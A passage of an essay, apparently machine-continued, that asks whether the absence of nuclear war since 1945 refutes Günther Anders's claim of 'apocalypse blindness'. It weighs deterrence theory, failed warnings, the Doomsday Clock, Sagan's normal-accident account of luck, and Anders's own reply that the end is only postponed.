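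Mueller accepts that nuclear war would be worse. He says that a jump from the fiftieth floor is more terrifying to think about than one from the fifth, but that anyone who finds life even slightly satisfying will avoid both. He finds it highly unlikely that leaders would be "so unimaginative as to need such reminding" of what a big war is like. These leaders could remember 1945, so they did not have to imagine anything new. Anders could accept all of this and keep his idea of the Promethean gap, since he never said that people cannot fear a war like the one they have just survived. But the gap would then have little to do with whether another Hiroshima happened.

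### What deterrence theorists reply

Robert Jervis, a theorist of deterrence, answered Mueller in the same issue of *International Security*. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, he agrees that deterrence rarely requires near-total destruction. But he thinks Mueller's fifth-floor comparison is misleading, because most people in the defeated countries survived. Many of them later prospered, and their children have mostly done well.

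The Second World War also had winners. Jervis suggests that the Russians may have thought it worth their losses, because it brought them power and prestige as well as saving them from Hitler. A country with conventional weapons can hope to profit from a war, especially if it expects to win quickly, as Germany did in 1939–40 and Israel in 1967. For many years most American officials believed that the Soviet Union could win a conventional war in Europe without heavy losses. A conventional war also does its damage slowly, so either side can try to make peace before the damage becomes intolerable, whereas a nuclear war could destroy both sides within days or hours.

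The point about quick victories is the most damaging to Mueller, because he says that the people who started both world wars expected to avoid a long one. Leaders can remember the last war and still persuade themselves that the next will be different. Mueller admits that nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons, so nobody can prove how much the bomb added. But Jervis's reply doesn't help Anders much either, because if Jervis is right, the bomb made a deliberate war between the superpowers less likely. Mueller quotes Waltz and Robert Art as calling the probability of such a war "practically nil".

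Mueller argues that countries start wars when they expect to profit, and he allows generously for leaders who are stupid or miscalculate. But an officer who wrongly believes that enemy missiles are already in the air isn't calculating a profit, so the argument doesn't cover a war that nobody chose. Jervis lists inadvertence, loss of control and irrationality as ways a war could still begin. Tannenwald, writing in the same 2018 issue of *Foreign Affairs* as Mueller, argued that there had been enough near misses to make complacency dangerous.

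Even Kennan, one of Mueller's best witnesses, was alarmed, though he thought the Soviet Union did not want a war in Europe. Humphry (1982) quotes a 1981 speech in Washington in which Kennan said that people had gone on piling up missiles "like men in a dream, like lemmings heading for the sea". The contentment of the great powers is good evidence that they would not have attacked each other on purpose, but it does little to show that the danger as a whole was small.

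### Three kinds of warning

Mueller also relies on the record of warnings about disasters that never happened. The record is embarrassing, but it mixes three kinds of claim: that disaster would come by a certain date, that it would come unless something changed, and that it could come. Decades without nuclear war clearly refute only the first kind, and only once the date has passed.

In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years, according to Mueller. A few accidents would have fulfilled this prediction, so it wasn't quite a forecast of nuclear war. But apart from tests, no nuclear weapon exploded in those ten years, and having said "certainty", Snow couldn't claim he had meant only that explosions were likely. Mueller doesn't mention any conditions on the prediction, but if Snow meant that the weapons would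 go off unless governments curbed the arms race, he could at least have pointed to the test ban treaty of 1963.

In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would happen "before the end of the present century": the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. None of them had happened by 2000. Perhaps half a century of armed peace counts as unforeseeable, but a forecast that makes an exception for surprises is of little use.

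Hans Morgenthau, an eminent international relations theorist, said in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war and that nothing could be done about it. He gave no date, so he could still turn out to be right, but the Cold War ended about a decade later without such a war, and his forecast now looks nearly as wrong as Snow's.

Conditional warnings are harder to judge, because someone must decide whether the condition was met. The strategist Herman Kahn thought it "most unlikely" that the world could live with an uncontrolled arms race for decades. The superpowers began to limit theirs by treaty in 1972, so survival doesn't show that Kahn was wrong. Jonathan Schell ran a greater risk of being proved wrong in 1982, when he wrote that people would either "sink into the final coma" or rise up and rid the earth of nuclear weapons. Forty-four years later they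 have done neither. RAND's *Perspective on Nuclear Energy* describes a similar belief from the start of the nuclear age, that keeping nuclear arms would lead to "inevitable holocaust", and comments that "we like our choices simple". When people ignore a warning's condition for decades and the disaster still doesn't come, the warning loses credibility, although whoever gave it can always say that it may yet come true.

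A warning that nuclear war could happen is a much weaker claim than a prediction that it will. Lord Mountbatten, the former chief of Britain's armed forces, said in 1979 that the world stood "on the brink of the final abyss", as Humphry reports. The world could stay on the brink for a long time without a war. To refute Mountbatten, a critic would have to show that war was never likely, and the fact that it didn't happen is only weak evidence of that. Kennedy hedged in the same way during the 1960 campaign, when he said there *might* be ten, fifteen or twenty nuclear countries by the next election, though there were only five by then.

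Anders claimed that another Hiroshima was probable, not just possible, but he didn't call it certain or say when it would happen. The decades without nuclear war count against his claim, but less than they count against Snow's.

Mueller's list shows that some very intelligent people were badly overconfident. But he chose these warnings because they failed, and they come from the people who worried most. A fair sample would include Winston Churchill, who suggested in 1955 that safety might be "the sturdy child of terror". More importantly, a warning can exaggerate a danger that is still serious. If the chance of nuclear war during the Cold War was one in five, Snow was far off in calling it a "certainty", but people were still wrong to be calm.

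### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock looks like the longest-running nuclear forecast. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and in 1947 it put a clock on its cover, with midnight standing for catastrophe. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, set the hands at seven minutes to midnight because she thought they looked right there. The editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided when to move them until he died in 1973. According to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, a board of 18 experts now meets twice a year to discuss events and trends.

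The Clock moved to three minutes to midnight in 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test, and to two in 1953, after the superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. It was back at seven by 1960. The *Bulletin* moved it to 12 minutes after the test ban treaty of 1963 and to 17 in 1991, its furthest from midnight. Since 27 January 2026 it has stood at 85 seconds, the closest yet.

The Doomsday Clock's settings would make odd forecasts. UnHerd's *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off* (2020) notes that the Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis, which ended too quickly for the Clock to be reset. In 2007 it stood at five minutes, so anyone who read it as a measure of immediate danger would have to conclude that 2007 was more dangerous than October 1962.

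The people who set the Doomsday Clock say that it is "not a forecasting tool" and that they study past events and existing trends, in answers to common questions reposted by the website TRANSCEND. Rabinowitch said the Clock was meant to reflect basic changes in a continuous danger rather than the ups and downs of international politics. On that understanding, it did not need to be moved in response to the Cuban missile crisis. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, the magazine told its readers in 1949 that it was not advising them "that doomsday is near".

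But the *Bulletin* hasn't always been so careful. In 1953 it announced that "only a few more swings of the pendulum" would bring atomic explosions from Moscow to Chicago. Shortly before 2017 its board warned that "the probability of global catastrophe is very high". After such statements, the *Bulletin* can hardly complain when readers take the Clock for a forecast. Since 2007 the board has also considered climate change, so the 2026 setting of 85 seconds to midnight doesn't describe the same danger as the 1953 setting of two minutes.

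Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* says that the Clock "doesn't actually measure anything", which seems right. Eight decades without nuclear war do not refute the Clock, because its settings were never predictions of when war would come, but those settings are not evidence that war was likely either.

### Whether the calm was a sound judgement

Even if nuclear war was unlikely, the people who were calm about it in 1956 may not have worked this out. They could not read the Soviet documents that Mastny studied later, and officials with far more information were not calm about Soviet intentions. Mueller cites Gaddis's observation that in 1950 no American official could imagine that a world war would be avoided. Ordinary people may have judged the danger better than these officials did, but that could have been an accident.

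Mueller argues in *Atomic Obsession* that people's anxiety about nuclear destruction has not closely followed changes in the size or destructive power of the arsenals. He means this as a criticism of the anxious, but if fear doesn't follow the weapons, neither does calm. That would fit Anders's view that people's feelings have lost touch with what they have built. Mueller could answer that the size of an arsenal is the wrong test, because he thinks wars come from political quarrels and not from weapons. On that view, people were right to worry more when relations with Moscow were bad. This is a reasonable answer, but it would show that people judged politics well, not that they understood the bomb.

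### Why the restraint and overstatement readings conflict

The smaller the danger of nuclear war was, the less credit leaders deserve for avoiding it. This makes it hard for critics of Anders to argue both that leaders handled the danger wisely and that it was small anyway. If the great powers would have kept the peace without any fear of nuclear weapons, that fear can't be the main reason they kept it.

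John Mueller's *Atomic Obsession* calls the quest to control nuclear weapons mostly "an exercise in irrelevance". That quest includes the treaties that supporters of the restraint reading cite as proof that people understood the danger. His 1988 article calls the peace overdetermined, meaning it had more causes than it needed. Nuclear fear could be one of them, but on his account the peace would have survived without it. In 2018 he did grant that a healthy appreciation of the dangers had eventually led to better practices in strategy and safety. *Notes on Atomic Obsession (2009)*, which assesses his propositions one at a time, suggests that he underrates measures to control the weapons, but "not by a ton".

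Small wars against countries without the bomb are the hardest cases for Mueller, because his account of why nobody wanted a third world war doesn't cover them. For these wars, he argues that there was never a compelling military reason to use nuclear weapons, since conventional ones could destroy almost any target about as well. But the planners who found targets in Korea, and Dulles and Radford after them, evidently thought there was something to gain from using them. The restraint reading fits the evidence better in those cases, but Mueller better explains why the Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe.

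The two readings also refute different parts of Anders's diagnosis. If leaders held back because they understood what the bomb would do, he was wrong about blindness, though the danger may have been as great as he thought. If there was little danger, he was wrong to call another Hiroshima probable, but people may still have been as blind as he said.

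## The case that survival was luck and supports Anders

If nuclear war was a serious danger and leaders did not have it under control, luck must be part of the reason it hasn't happened since 1945. This reading appeals to Anders's defenders because people who survived by luck can't cite their survival as proof that they understood the bomb. It is harder to say whether surviving by luck also means they were blind to the danger.

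Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, has done more than most to make luck a subject of research, though he considers it only part of the explanation. *The nuclear gamble*, a European Commission summary of his project published on CORDIS, quotes him as saying that deterrence has not been a perfect success and that the world has avoided unwanted nuclear explosions "also thanks to luck".

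### What counts as luck

In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, Pelopidas (2020) criticizes scholars for failing to account for nuclear luck, which political and military leaders have long acknowledged. He counts an outcome as lucky if it did not depend on anyone's control, or if it came about because control failed. If a bomb falls from a crashing plane and doesn't explode because a wire happened to snap, that is luck, whereas it would be control if a switch designed for the purpose had stopped it. It would also be luck if an order to fire never arrived because the radio had broken.

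*Luck in war*, published in Armed Forces Journal, uses the word more loosely, treating luck and contingency as the same thing. By that definition, a treaty is lucky whenever the negotiations might have failed, and so is almost everything else in history. Pelopidas's narrower definition is more useful here because it separates what people managed from what merely happened to them.

Survival can be lucky in this sense even when it was likely. A man who crosses a quiet road with his eyes shut will probably reach the other side, but he gets there by luck. If he crosses a busy road with his eyes open, he runs a greater risk but may owe his survival to skill. So showing that humanity survived by luck would not show how likely nuclear war was, and Anders's claim that another Hiroshima was probable needs separate support.

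Good judgement is harder to separate from luck. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false and dismissed it, although his instructions required him to report it. He later called this judgement a "50–50" guess, according to Katzenstein (2025) in *The Missiles of 1962*. The Soviet Union was lucky that he made it, because nobody had designed the system to rely on a disobedient officer, and somebody else could have been on duty. Katzenstein adds that Petrov was the only officer on his team with a civilian education.

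A critic can fairly reply that officers' good sense isn't random. If most of them would hesitate before helping to start a nuclear war, the system has an unwritten safeguard. Their hesitation would also count against Anders's view that people's inhibitions are weakest when the act is largest.

### Why Sagan expects accidents

The theory behind the luck reading comes from *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz on the spread of nuclear weapons. Sagan compares two accounts of how organisations handle dangerous technology. One of them, high reliability theory, holds that a well-run organisation can almost eliminate serious accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) explains that the leaders of such an organisation must put safety first, provide backups, train constantly, let the people nearest to a problem respond to it, and learn from near misses.

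Sagan prefers normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed. According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, the theory applies to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee. Tight coupling means trouble spreads from part to part before anyone can step in. The theory predicts that a system with both properties will have serious accidents sooner or later, even if everyone is competent and careful.

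Nuclear forces have both properties, partly because governments wanted them to. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan says that the United States asked its military for forces that would always work, even after a catastrophic attack, and would never have a serious accident or be used without authorisation. These demands conflict, because forces built to launch within minutes of a warning leave commanders only minutes to find out whether it is false.

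The usual remedy is to add another safeguard, but that also adds a part that can interact with the rest of the system. In October 1962, a test tape meant to make the warning system more reliable was simulating a missile launch from Cuba just as a satellite came over the horizon, and confused radar operators reported an attack on Florida.

The people inside the system also have different aims. In *More Will Be Worse*, his side of the debate with Waltz, Sagan argues that large organisations act by routine, tend to accept the first tolerable option and lose sight of their overall purpose while pursuing narrow goals. Their units also have interests of their own, and a unit whose job is to launch missiles quickly has little reason to want a lock on them. Katzenstein reports that for almost twenty years the launch code for America's Minuteman missiles was a row of zeros, despite a 1962 presidential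 order to make the system more secure.

An organisation could correct such faults by learning from its mistakes, but Sagan thinks nuclear organisations actively resist this. According to Katzenstein, Sagan found strong evidence for both theories and chose between them on this point. Chatham House describes how harsh punishment can make staff afraid that reporting errors will harm their careers, and can lead commanders to cover up incidents. In 2014 the US Air Force reported that it had suspended 34 missile-launch officers for cheating in proficiency tests. Even when someone finds a remedy, the organisation may be slow to adopt it. Between 1968 and 1972 engineers at Sandia National Laboratories worked out how to make American bombs safer in fires and plane crashes, but the military kept older weapons that didn't meet the 1968 safety standards on quick-reaction alert until 1990.

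Sagan chose the American military because it should have been the hardest case for his theory. It had plenty of money, strict discipline and every reason to avoid an accident that could kill its own members and their families. If accidents kept happening there, he could expect them anywhere. He concludes that the military performed worse than people knew, but still "with more success than we should have reasonably expected", and he blames the problems on the inherent limits of organisational safety rather than on anyone's incompetence.

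After the Cuban crisis, American bombers flew some 20 million miles on airborne alert without a reported accident. There were many serious accidents at other times, but none caused a nuclear explosion. If there had been twenty, each with an even chance of causing one, the odds of escaping every time would have been about one in a million. So either most of the accidents were much less dangerous than that, or safeguards did much to prevent explosions. This is consistent with the luck reading, on which luck was only part of the explanation.

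Like Morgenthau's forecast, normal accident theory sets no date. Sagan therefore sensibly treats near misses as evidence, but his case depends on the claim that these incidents really came close to disaster.

### Officials who credited luck

NTI's *A Perfect Record* notes that two former American defense secretaries, Robert McNamara and William Perry, have stressed the role of luck in the record since 1945. In 1963 McNamara told Pentagon officials, in remarks that stayed secret for decades, that a bomb from a B-52 that broke up over North Carolina had failed to explode "by the slightest margin of chance". If McNamara was right about the engineering, this was luck in exactly Pelopidas's sense.

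At a conference in Havana in 1992, McNamara learned that Soviet forces in Cuba had already had short-range nuclear weapons in October 1962, and that the local commander had controlled them for several days. According to Katzenstein, McNamara had to grab the table to steady himself. He told the conference that if the United States had invaded, there was a "99 percent probability" that nuclear war would have begun. Katzenstein points out that such precision has no basis.

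But the United States didn't invade. Kennedy's restraint looks like luck because he didn't know about those weapons, but he held back partly because he feared a war that neither side could stop. Katzenstein writes that by the end Kennedy and Khrushchev were both fighting the dread of inadvertent nuclear war rather than each other. Kennedy's restraint therefore seems to have been more than luck, since he recognized the danger even though he underestimated it.

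Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, advised Kennedy during the crisis and credited luck for the outcome in a 1969 *Esquire* article, which Pelopidas cites. Acheson had wanted Kennedy to bomb the missile sites, so he had his own reasons to attribute a milder policy's success to luck. He could still be right, but his testimony is weaker evidence than McNamara's, because McNamara was giving up some of the credit for his own side's success.

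Other officials have been much more confident. NTI quotes a former Air Force chief of staff who put the chance of a missile launch without the president's authority "as close to zero as anything I can imagine". He may well be right, but a war could also start if a president believed a false warning and authorised the launch himself.

### Why success looks like skill

This confidence rests on a record that nobody has seen in full. Chatham House says that little is known about past accidents in most nuclear states, partly because governments worry about revealing weaknesses. Outsiders' knowledge comes disproportionately from the United States, which has declassified more than most. Officials may have seen more, but probably not the mistakes their subordinates hid from them. Secrecy could also lead critics to imagine worse accidents than there were, but on balance it probably favours confidence,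 since institutions are keener to publish successes than failures.

The successes are misleading as well. UNIDIR's *A Limit to Safety* (2023) borrows an illustration from the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who adapted it from Bertrand Russell. A turkey becomes surer with every feeding that people have its interests at heart, until it is killed the day before Thanksgiving. The turkey makes the common error of treating each quiet day as evidence of the farmer's good intentions, when the day would have looked the same if the farmer planned to kill it. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the farmer had a date in mind and nobody has set one for nuclear war. Pelopidas finds a similar bias in scholarship on nuclear weapons, because the scholars study only a world that survived.

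People also remember crises as more orderly than they were. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, gave the Cuban missile crisis its best-known summary, in which the two sides were eyeball to eyeball and the Soviet Union blinked. The story was originally told as a triumph of cool heads. Katzenstein, who draws on James Blight's psychological study of the crisis, thinks that people dislike the idea that chance decided something so important, so they forget how confused and frightened they were. On this account, fear helped to end the crisis, but people later forgot it and credited skill. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), Pelopidas warns that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself dangerous, and finds it particularly acute in France.

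There is direct evidence that officials overrate their own judgement. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) assessed some 2,000 national security officials and found them "overwhelmingly overconfident". They were especially prone to false positives, which would be dangerous in a missile-warning centre. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott (2026) lists four biases that affect nuclear decisions, including overconfidence and the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go more smoothly than they do. She is particularly worried about authoritarian leaders, whom institutions and public opinion restrain less.

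None of this is apocalypse blindness, though. A general who is right only 70 percent of the time when he is 95 percent sure has misjudged probabilities, but he may still have a vivid idea of what a nuclear war would be like. The 2025 assessment also found that two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' judgements, whereas Anders didn't know whether a lifetime of moral stretching exercises would work.

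### Why luck does not prove blindness

If the world has avoided nuclear war by luck, its survival is not evidence against Anders's diagnosis, but the luck is not evidence for it either. People can depend on luck because they haven't noticed a danger, but they can also notice it and go ahead because they think the alternative is worse or can't get anyone else to stop. A woman who drives over an icy mountain pass at night because her child needs a hospital may see the danger perfectly well and still arrive by luck.

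Sagan's theory explains the danger without referring to blindness. Complex, tightly coupled systems produce accidents whether or not their operators can picture the worst result. If a false alarm had led to war in 1962, another Hiroshima would have happened, as Anders feared, but not necessarily because of the Promethean gap. Sagan's account of organisations supports at most Anders's claims about the division of labour, not those about the imagination.

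To infer apocalypse blindness from lucky survival, Anders's defenders must also show that people tolerated such risky machinery *because* they could not imagine the end it might cause.

Van Munster and Sylvest (2019), in *Appetite for destruction*, provide material for the best version of this case. In their account of Anders, governments presented the bomb as protection against a threat, so people stopped seeing the bomb itself as a threat. People spoke of new "generations" of weapons, as if bombs grew up naturally and it would be wrong to stand in their way. Experts claimed the subject for themselves and treated citizens who objected as meddlers. Anders replied that these citizens were only interfering in their own business. If the bomb is too big for people to react to, as Anders thought, they have no strong motive to ask why the missiles are on alert.

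Evidence from outside Anders's own writings supports some of this. CORDIS reports that Pelopidas's project, using surveys and archives in several countries, found that nuclear weapons create barriers to democratic accountability. Some of the risk also seems to have served no purpose. In *On the Brink*, a 2013 review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, Sagan wrote that no goal or policy for the American arsenal required more than a thousand weapons on a hair trigger. It is reasonable to suspect that people who run a terrible risk for no purpose haven't grasped it.

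But "could not imagine" can mean failing to imagine how a nuclear war would begin or failing to imagine what it would destroy, and Anders's claim is about the second. According to Katzenstein, Schelling was exuberant at the start of the Cuban crisis because he expected a Soviet humiliation, and he could not understand the anxiety around Kennedy. When the film director Stanley Kubrick later asked him for a plausible way a nuclear war might start, Schelling couldn't think of one. That was a failure to imagine causes, as was the failure to foresee the interactions Sagan describes. Planners who left some of the bomb's effects out of their estimates are better evidence for Anders.

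There are also simpler explanations for why people tolerated the machinery. Schelling wanted governments to use the risk of an accident. His "threat that leaves something to chance" makes both sides afraid that events will get out of hand, so a strategist who adopts it accepts the danger deliberately. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, list leaders' self-control as a source of risk alongside accidents, which suggests that the gamble is less calculated than Schelling hoped, but people still choose it. Military commanders feared that weapons with more locks might not work when needed. Bureaucratic and military interests largely explain why Sandia's engineers had to wait until 1990.

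The premise also implies that people would tolerate the machinery of nuclear war only until they came to fear the end. The evidence is mixed. After the Cuban missile crisis frightened them in 1962, American and Soviet officials set up a direct line between their capitals and tightened their command procedures, but they kept their missiles ready. The public has not always been indifferent. According to CORDIS, the project's survey found strong opposition to nuclear testing in the United States and allied countries in 2020 and helped stop a proposal to resume tests.

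The size of the arsenals is the best evidence for Anders's defenders. McNamara estimated in 1964 that about 400 nuclear weapons could kill a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy more than two-thirds of Soviet industry. By 1967, when he was still defense secretary, the United States had 31,000. Many of these were for use on the battlefield, but the total is still absurd, and Anders would have said that only people who calculate without imagining could have arrived at it. Yet the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened McNamara in 1962, and decades later he still teared up when an interviewer asked about it. Either someone can feel such fear and still be blind in Anders's sense, or blindness does not explain most of those warheads. Competition among the military services and commands, which Sagan describes, is an obvious alternative explanation.

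## The case that Anders described a condition and did not predict a war

If Anders never said that a war would come, his defenders don't need to explain the absence of nuclear war by restraint, luck or a small danger. On this reading, he said that since 1945 people have been able to end humanity and can't take this in. A doctor who diagnoses a weak heart isn't wrong just because the patient is still alive ten years later.

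Anders gave this defence himself, in his essay *Apocalypse without Kingdom*, so it was not invented by admirers after the war failed to arrive. The essay came out in English in 2019. Schwarzböck, in *el maestro del apocalipsis*, a prologue to the Spanish edition, dates the German original to 1960. According to Mosshammer (2012), in *Der Begriff der Geschichte bei Günther Anders*, Anders first published it in 1972, in a collection of pieces on the bomb that he had written between 1958 and 1967. So when he wrote the essay, about fifteen years had passed without nuclear war, and the Cuban missile crisis was still to come.

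### "Not yet" and "never"

Anders has an imaginary optimist raise the objection that the years already survived prove people can live with the bomb and keep the danger at bay. The optimist adds that "the exam is already behind us", because people got through the most dangerous period, when one country had a monopoly and nobody had experience with the weapons, and each side now deters the other.

Anders replies that citing the years without nuclear war against him confuses "not yet" with "never". So far, only the precondition for the catastrophe has been met: the means have been invented. The catastrophe itself could still happen at any time.

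That is a good answer to anyone who thinks nuclear war has become impossible, but the optimist claims only that people have shown they can cope. A surgeon who has performed a thousand operations without losing a patient may lose the next one, yet her patients are right to prefer her to a beginner. To answer the optimist, Anders would have to show that something other than competence explains the good record, as those who credit luck try to do. Instead he mostly warns that the optimist's view is dangerous. He thinks nothing would be more disastrous than for people to be unsure whether the catastrophe is still ahead of them. He may be right about the danger, but that would not show that the optimist's view is false.

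### The Christians who waited

Anders looked for people who had been in this position before and found only the first generations of Christians. Jesus had sent out his disciples with the promise that the Son of Man would come before they had gone through the cities of Israel. He did not come, and Paul's generation had to keep insisting on an end that hadn't happened, because giving it up would have meant giving up the main article of their faith.

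Christians coped with the delay of God's kingdom in several ways. Some went on expecting the end any day. Others decided that the end happened inside people, at baptism, or that the kingdom was already present as the Church. Believers even treated the delay as a kind of proof that the kingdom was coming, because they thought Satan had to enjoy one last triumph first.

Anders thinks people since 1945, like the Christians before them, have been living in a *Frist*, a German word for the time that remains before a deadline. They laugh at anyone who tells them so, and somebody has to stop them from treating the delay as a refutation. The optimists use the argument from delay to keep disbelievers from changing their minds, although the Christians had used it to sustain belief.

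Anders gave his critics an easy argument when he compared himself to Christians whose expected doom never came, because he was an unbeliever and thought they had been wrong. Schwarzböck thinks he did this knowingly and enjoyed arguing for and against himself. She ends by remarking that what characterises every catastrophe is that it doesn't deign to arrive, but the one at Hiroshima did.

Anders's main reply is that this time the threat is real. The bombs exist, so he thinks that people have been able to speak literally of the end of the world only since 1945. People would also cause this end themselves. Christians expected it as a punishment for their guilt, whereas people now are guilty of manufacturing the bombs that would cause it, and they can decide not to use them. Nothing would come afterwards, whereas Christians expected the kingdom of God to follow the destruction and, on Anders's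 reading, communists expected the classless society to follow the revolution. The essay gets its title from the apocalypse he asks readers to think about, one with no kingdom after it.

This last difference helps Anders's defenders more than he seems to notice. The early Christians hoped for the end, so every year without it was a disappointment they had to explain away, whereas Anders hoped it would never come. He may have had a prophet's pride, but he had far less reason than they did to cling to the prophecy.

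Anders slips when he says that two thousand years have *proved* that the Christian threat was imaginary. If two thousand years without the apocalypse can count against Paul, then eighty-one years without nuclear war must count at least a little against Anders. He could answer that Jesus set a deadline, which soon passed, and that he himself set none. He could also say that we already know warheads exist, without having to wait. Both answers are reasonable, but the existence of the warheads only shows that the catastrophe is possible.

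### A time that people can prolong but not leave

Anders distinguishes the end of time, which is the catastrophe itself, from the time of the end, which is the age in which people can bring it about on any day. He isn't certain whether the end of time has come, but he is certain that we live in the time of the end and that this age is permanent, because people can't suddenly lose an ability they now have. As Mosshammer explains, nobody can revoke or forget the knowledge of how to make the weapons. The arts magazine The Brooklyn Rail compares the blueprints to Plato's eternal Ideas and concludes that the blueprints would outlast the last bomb.

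At most, then, people can keep postponing the end, and so make the time of the end endless. Every generation has to do this afresh. Decades of peace can't refute this view, since they are what successful postponement would produce. Centuries of peace couldn't refute it either, which is a reason to be slightly uneasy about the view.

Anders's view is open to criticism because knowing how to build a bomb is different from being able to end humanity today. If governments dismantled every weapon and shut the plants that produce the material for them, anyone who wanted to start again would need months or years, and others might notice and stop them. People would still face a danger their ancestors did not, but they would no longer live in the condition Anders describes, in which the end could come on any day. He also dates the start of that condition too early. In August 1945 the United States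 had only a handful of bombs, enough to destroy a few more cities but far too few to destroy humanity.

Postponing the end "endlessly" also requires the risk of a final war to keep falling. If the risk stayed at one in a thousand each year, humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of getting through the next thousand years, and less than a 1 percent chance of getting through five thousand. To have any real chance of postponing the end for ever, people would have to reduce the risk fast enough that the yearly chances, added together over all future years, came to a finite total. Anders says that people must win again and again, but he doesn't say that each win must also make the next one easier.

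Anders says only that people may manage to keep delaying the end, and he leaves open whether they will. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy is more fatalistic. In the abstract of a chapter on Anders, *Anders et la menace nucléaire*, Dupuy (2020) writes that the nuclear apocalypse is inscribed in the future and will necessarily happen, although people can delay it. That is a prediction, even without a date, so if Anders had meant it, he would have been forecasting a nuclear war.

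### Why a prophet would want to be wrong

In February 1959 Anders gave a two-day seminar at the Free University of Berlin on the moral problems of the atomic age. When the students asked for something to discuss, he gave them his "Theses for the Atomic Age", which he published in German in 1960 and in English in 1962. The Brooklyn Rail quotes his reason for writing, "I have published these words in order to prevent them from becoming true." He added that nothing was more frightful than to be right. Elsewhere in the 1972 collection he speaks of "prophylactic apocalypticians". Dries and Walker (2023), in *Endzeitstimmungsbild*, explain that the task of these apocalypticians is to look back on the end in advance, solely to prevent it.

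Anders also told this as a story, which Dupuy reproduces in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that never comes, so he puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only a man in mourning may wear, and goes into the city. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. He tells them that they have, and when they ask when it happened, he says, "Tomorrow." He has come to mourn tomorrow's dead today, because the day after tomorrow nobody will be left to mourn them. Then he goes home and washes off the ashes. That evening a carpenter knocks and offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false", and a roofer joins them later.

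The carpenter can't stop the rain, but Noah has said that no one will be alive to remember, and an ark can make that false. The carpenter takes Noah's words seriously by trying to refute them. Noah has to put on a performance because announcing the flood year after year had achieved nothing, as we would expect from Anders's distinction between knowing and grasping.

Hans Jonas, who had studied with Anders at Marburg, developed the same thought into an argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility*. Dupuy quotes him as saying that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". Jonas therefore thought that mocking the alarmists later because things had not turned out so badly would be the height of injustice, since "to have been wrong may have been their merit".

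Jonas says only that the alarmists "may" deserve credit, and that qualification matters. He is right that the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show the warning was foolish, but it doesn't show the warning worked either. If it did, even baseless warnings would get credit whenever a disaster didn't happen. Crediting the alarmists requires evidence that particular people listened to them and acted differently as a result.

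Dupuy thinks there is a deeper problem. In the ordinary way of thinking about prevention, the future branches, and a warning describes the branch that people will reach if they do nothing. In his example, a radio station says that a road will be jammed, drivers avoid it, and the road stays clear. The report only described what would have happened if nobody had listened, so it wasn't a failed prediction. A catastrophe that people prevent in this way forever remains something that *could* have happened.

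But Dupuy doubts that people act on mere possibilities, because they may know that something could happen and still not believe it. So he wants them to imagine looking back on the catastrophe as both fated and accidental, as audiences see the deaths in Greek tragedy. If the catastrophe really is fated, though, nobody can prevent it and warnings are pointless. Dupuy admits the paradox and thinks people can live with it. It seems simpler to say that Noah uses the language of fate to get people's attention and hopes the future is still open, as the carpenter clearly thinks it is.

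In Dupuy's abstract, the unknown date of the apocalypse also gives deterrence its peculiar "irrational rationality". Deterrence fails if nobody believes the threat or if somebody carries it out. This suggests that near misses can help, because they make the threat believable without carrying it out. A world that had some close calls might therefore be more careful than one that had none. The Cuban missile crisis seems to have had this effect on Kennedy and Khrushchev. But relying on near misses would be a poor way to make the time of the end endless, because they would have to keep happening to keep people frightened, and eventually one may lead to nuclear war.

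### Whether anyone listened

If Anders's defenders use Jonas's argument, they have to accept that some people understood the warnings, because otherwise the warnings couldn't have prevented anything. But if enough people understood the danger to prevent a war, apocalypse blindness can't be as universal as Anders said. If his defenders maintain that the blindness is universal, they can't credit the warnings with preventing war, and they still have to explain why the war he called probable didn't happen.

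They could fairly reply that protesters can change a politician's policy even if he never pictures a burned city. But the protesters have presumably imagined more of the destruction than he has.

Good evidence suggests that Anders had listeners. Pollmann writes in *The Second Death* that Anders saw himself as the mentor of the West German protests that began in 1958, and that his popularity there made him proud and slightly astonished. Costello (2014), in *Publishing Words to Prevent Them from Becoming True*, reports that polls in the late 1950s showed a majority of West Germans rejecting nuclear arms. One respondent told the researchers that "atomic weapons mean death". People who gave such answers weren't playing the subject down, which is what Anders accused everyone of doing in 1956. He might still have heard another "I know, I know!" in their answers, and a poll can't show how much they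 felt.

Costello writes that the fear receded and that no great disarmament followed. Dries and Walker say that Anders's 1972 collection came too late, because the movement he had helped to shape had died away. The book found its readers only after he reissued it in 1981, two years after NATO had decided to station new missiles in Europe. Dries and Walker think his warnings faded partly because the apocalypse did not come.

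This loss of interest is the slide from "not yet" to "never" that Anders described in 1960. It is also a sensible response to a danger that has faded, just as people sensibly ignore an alarm that keeps ringing when there is no fire. To know which it was, one would have to know whether the danger had fallen, and that can't be inferred from people's loss of interest.

### Where Anders does predict

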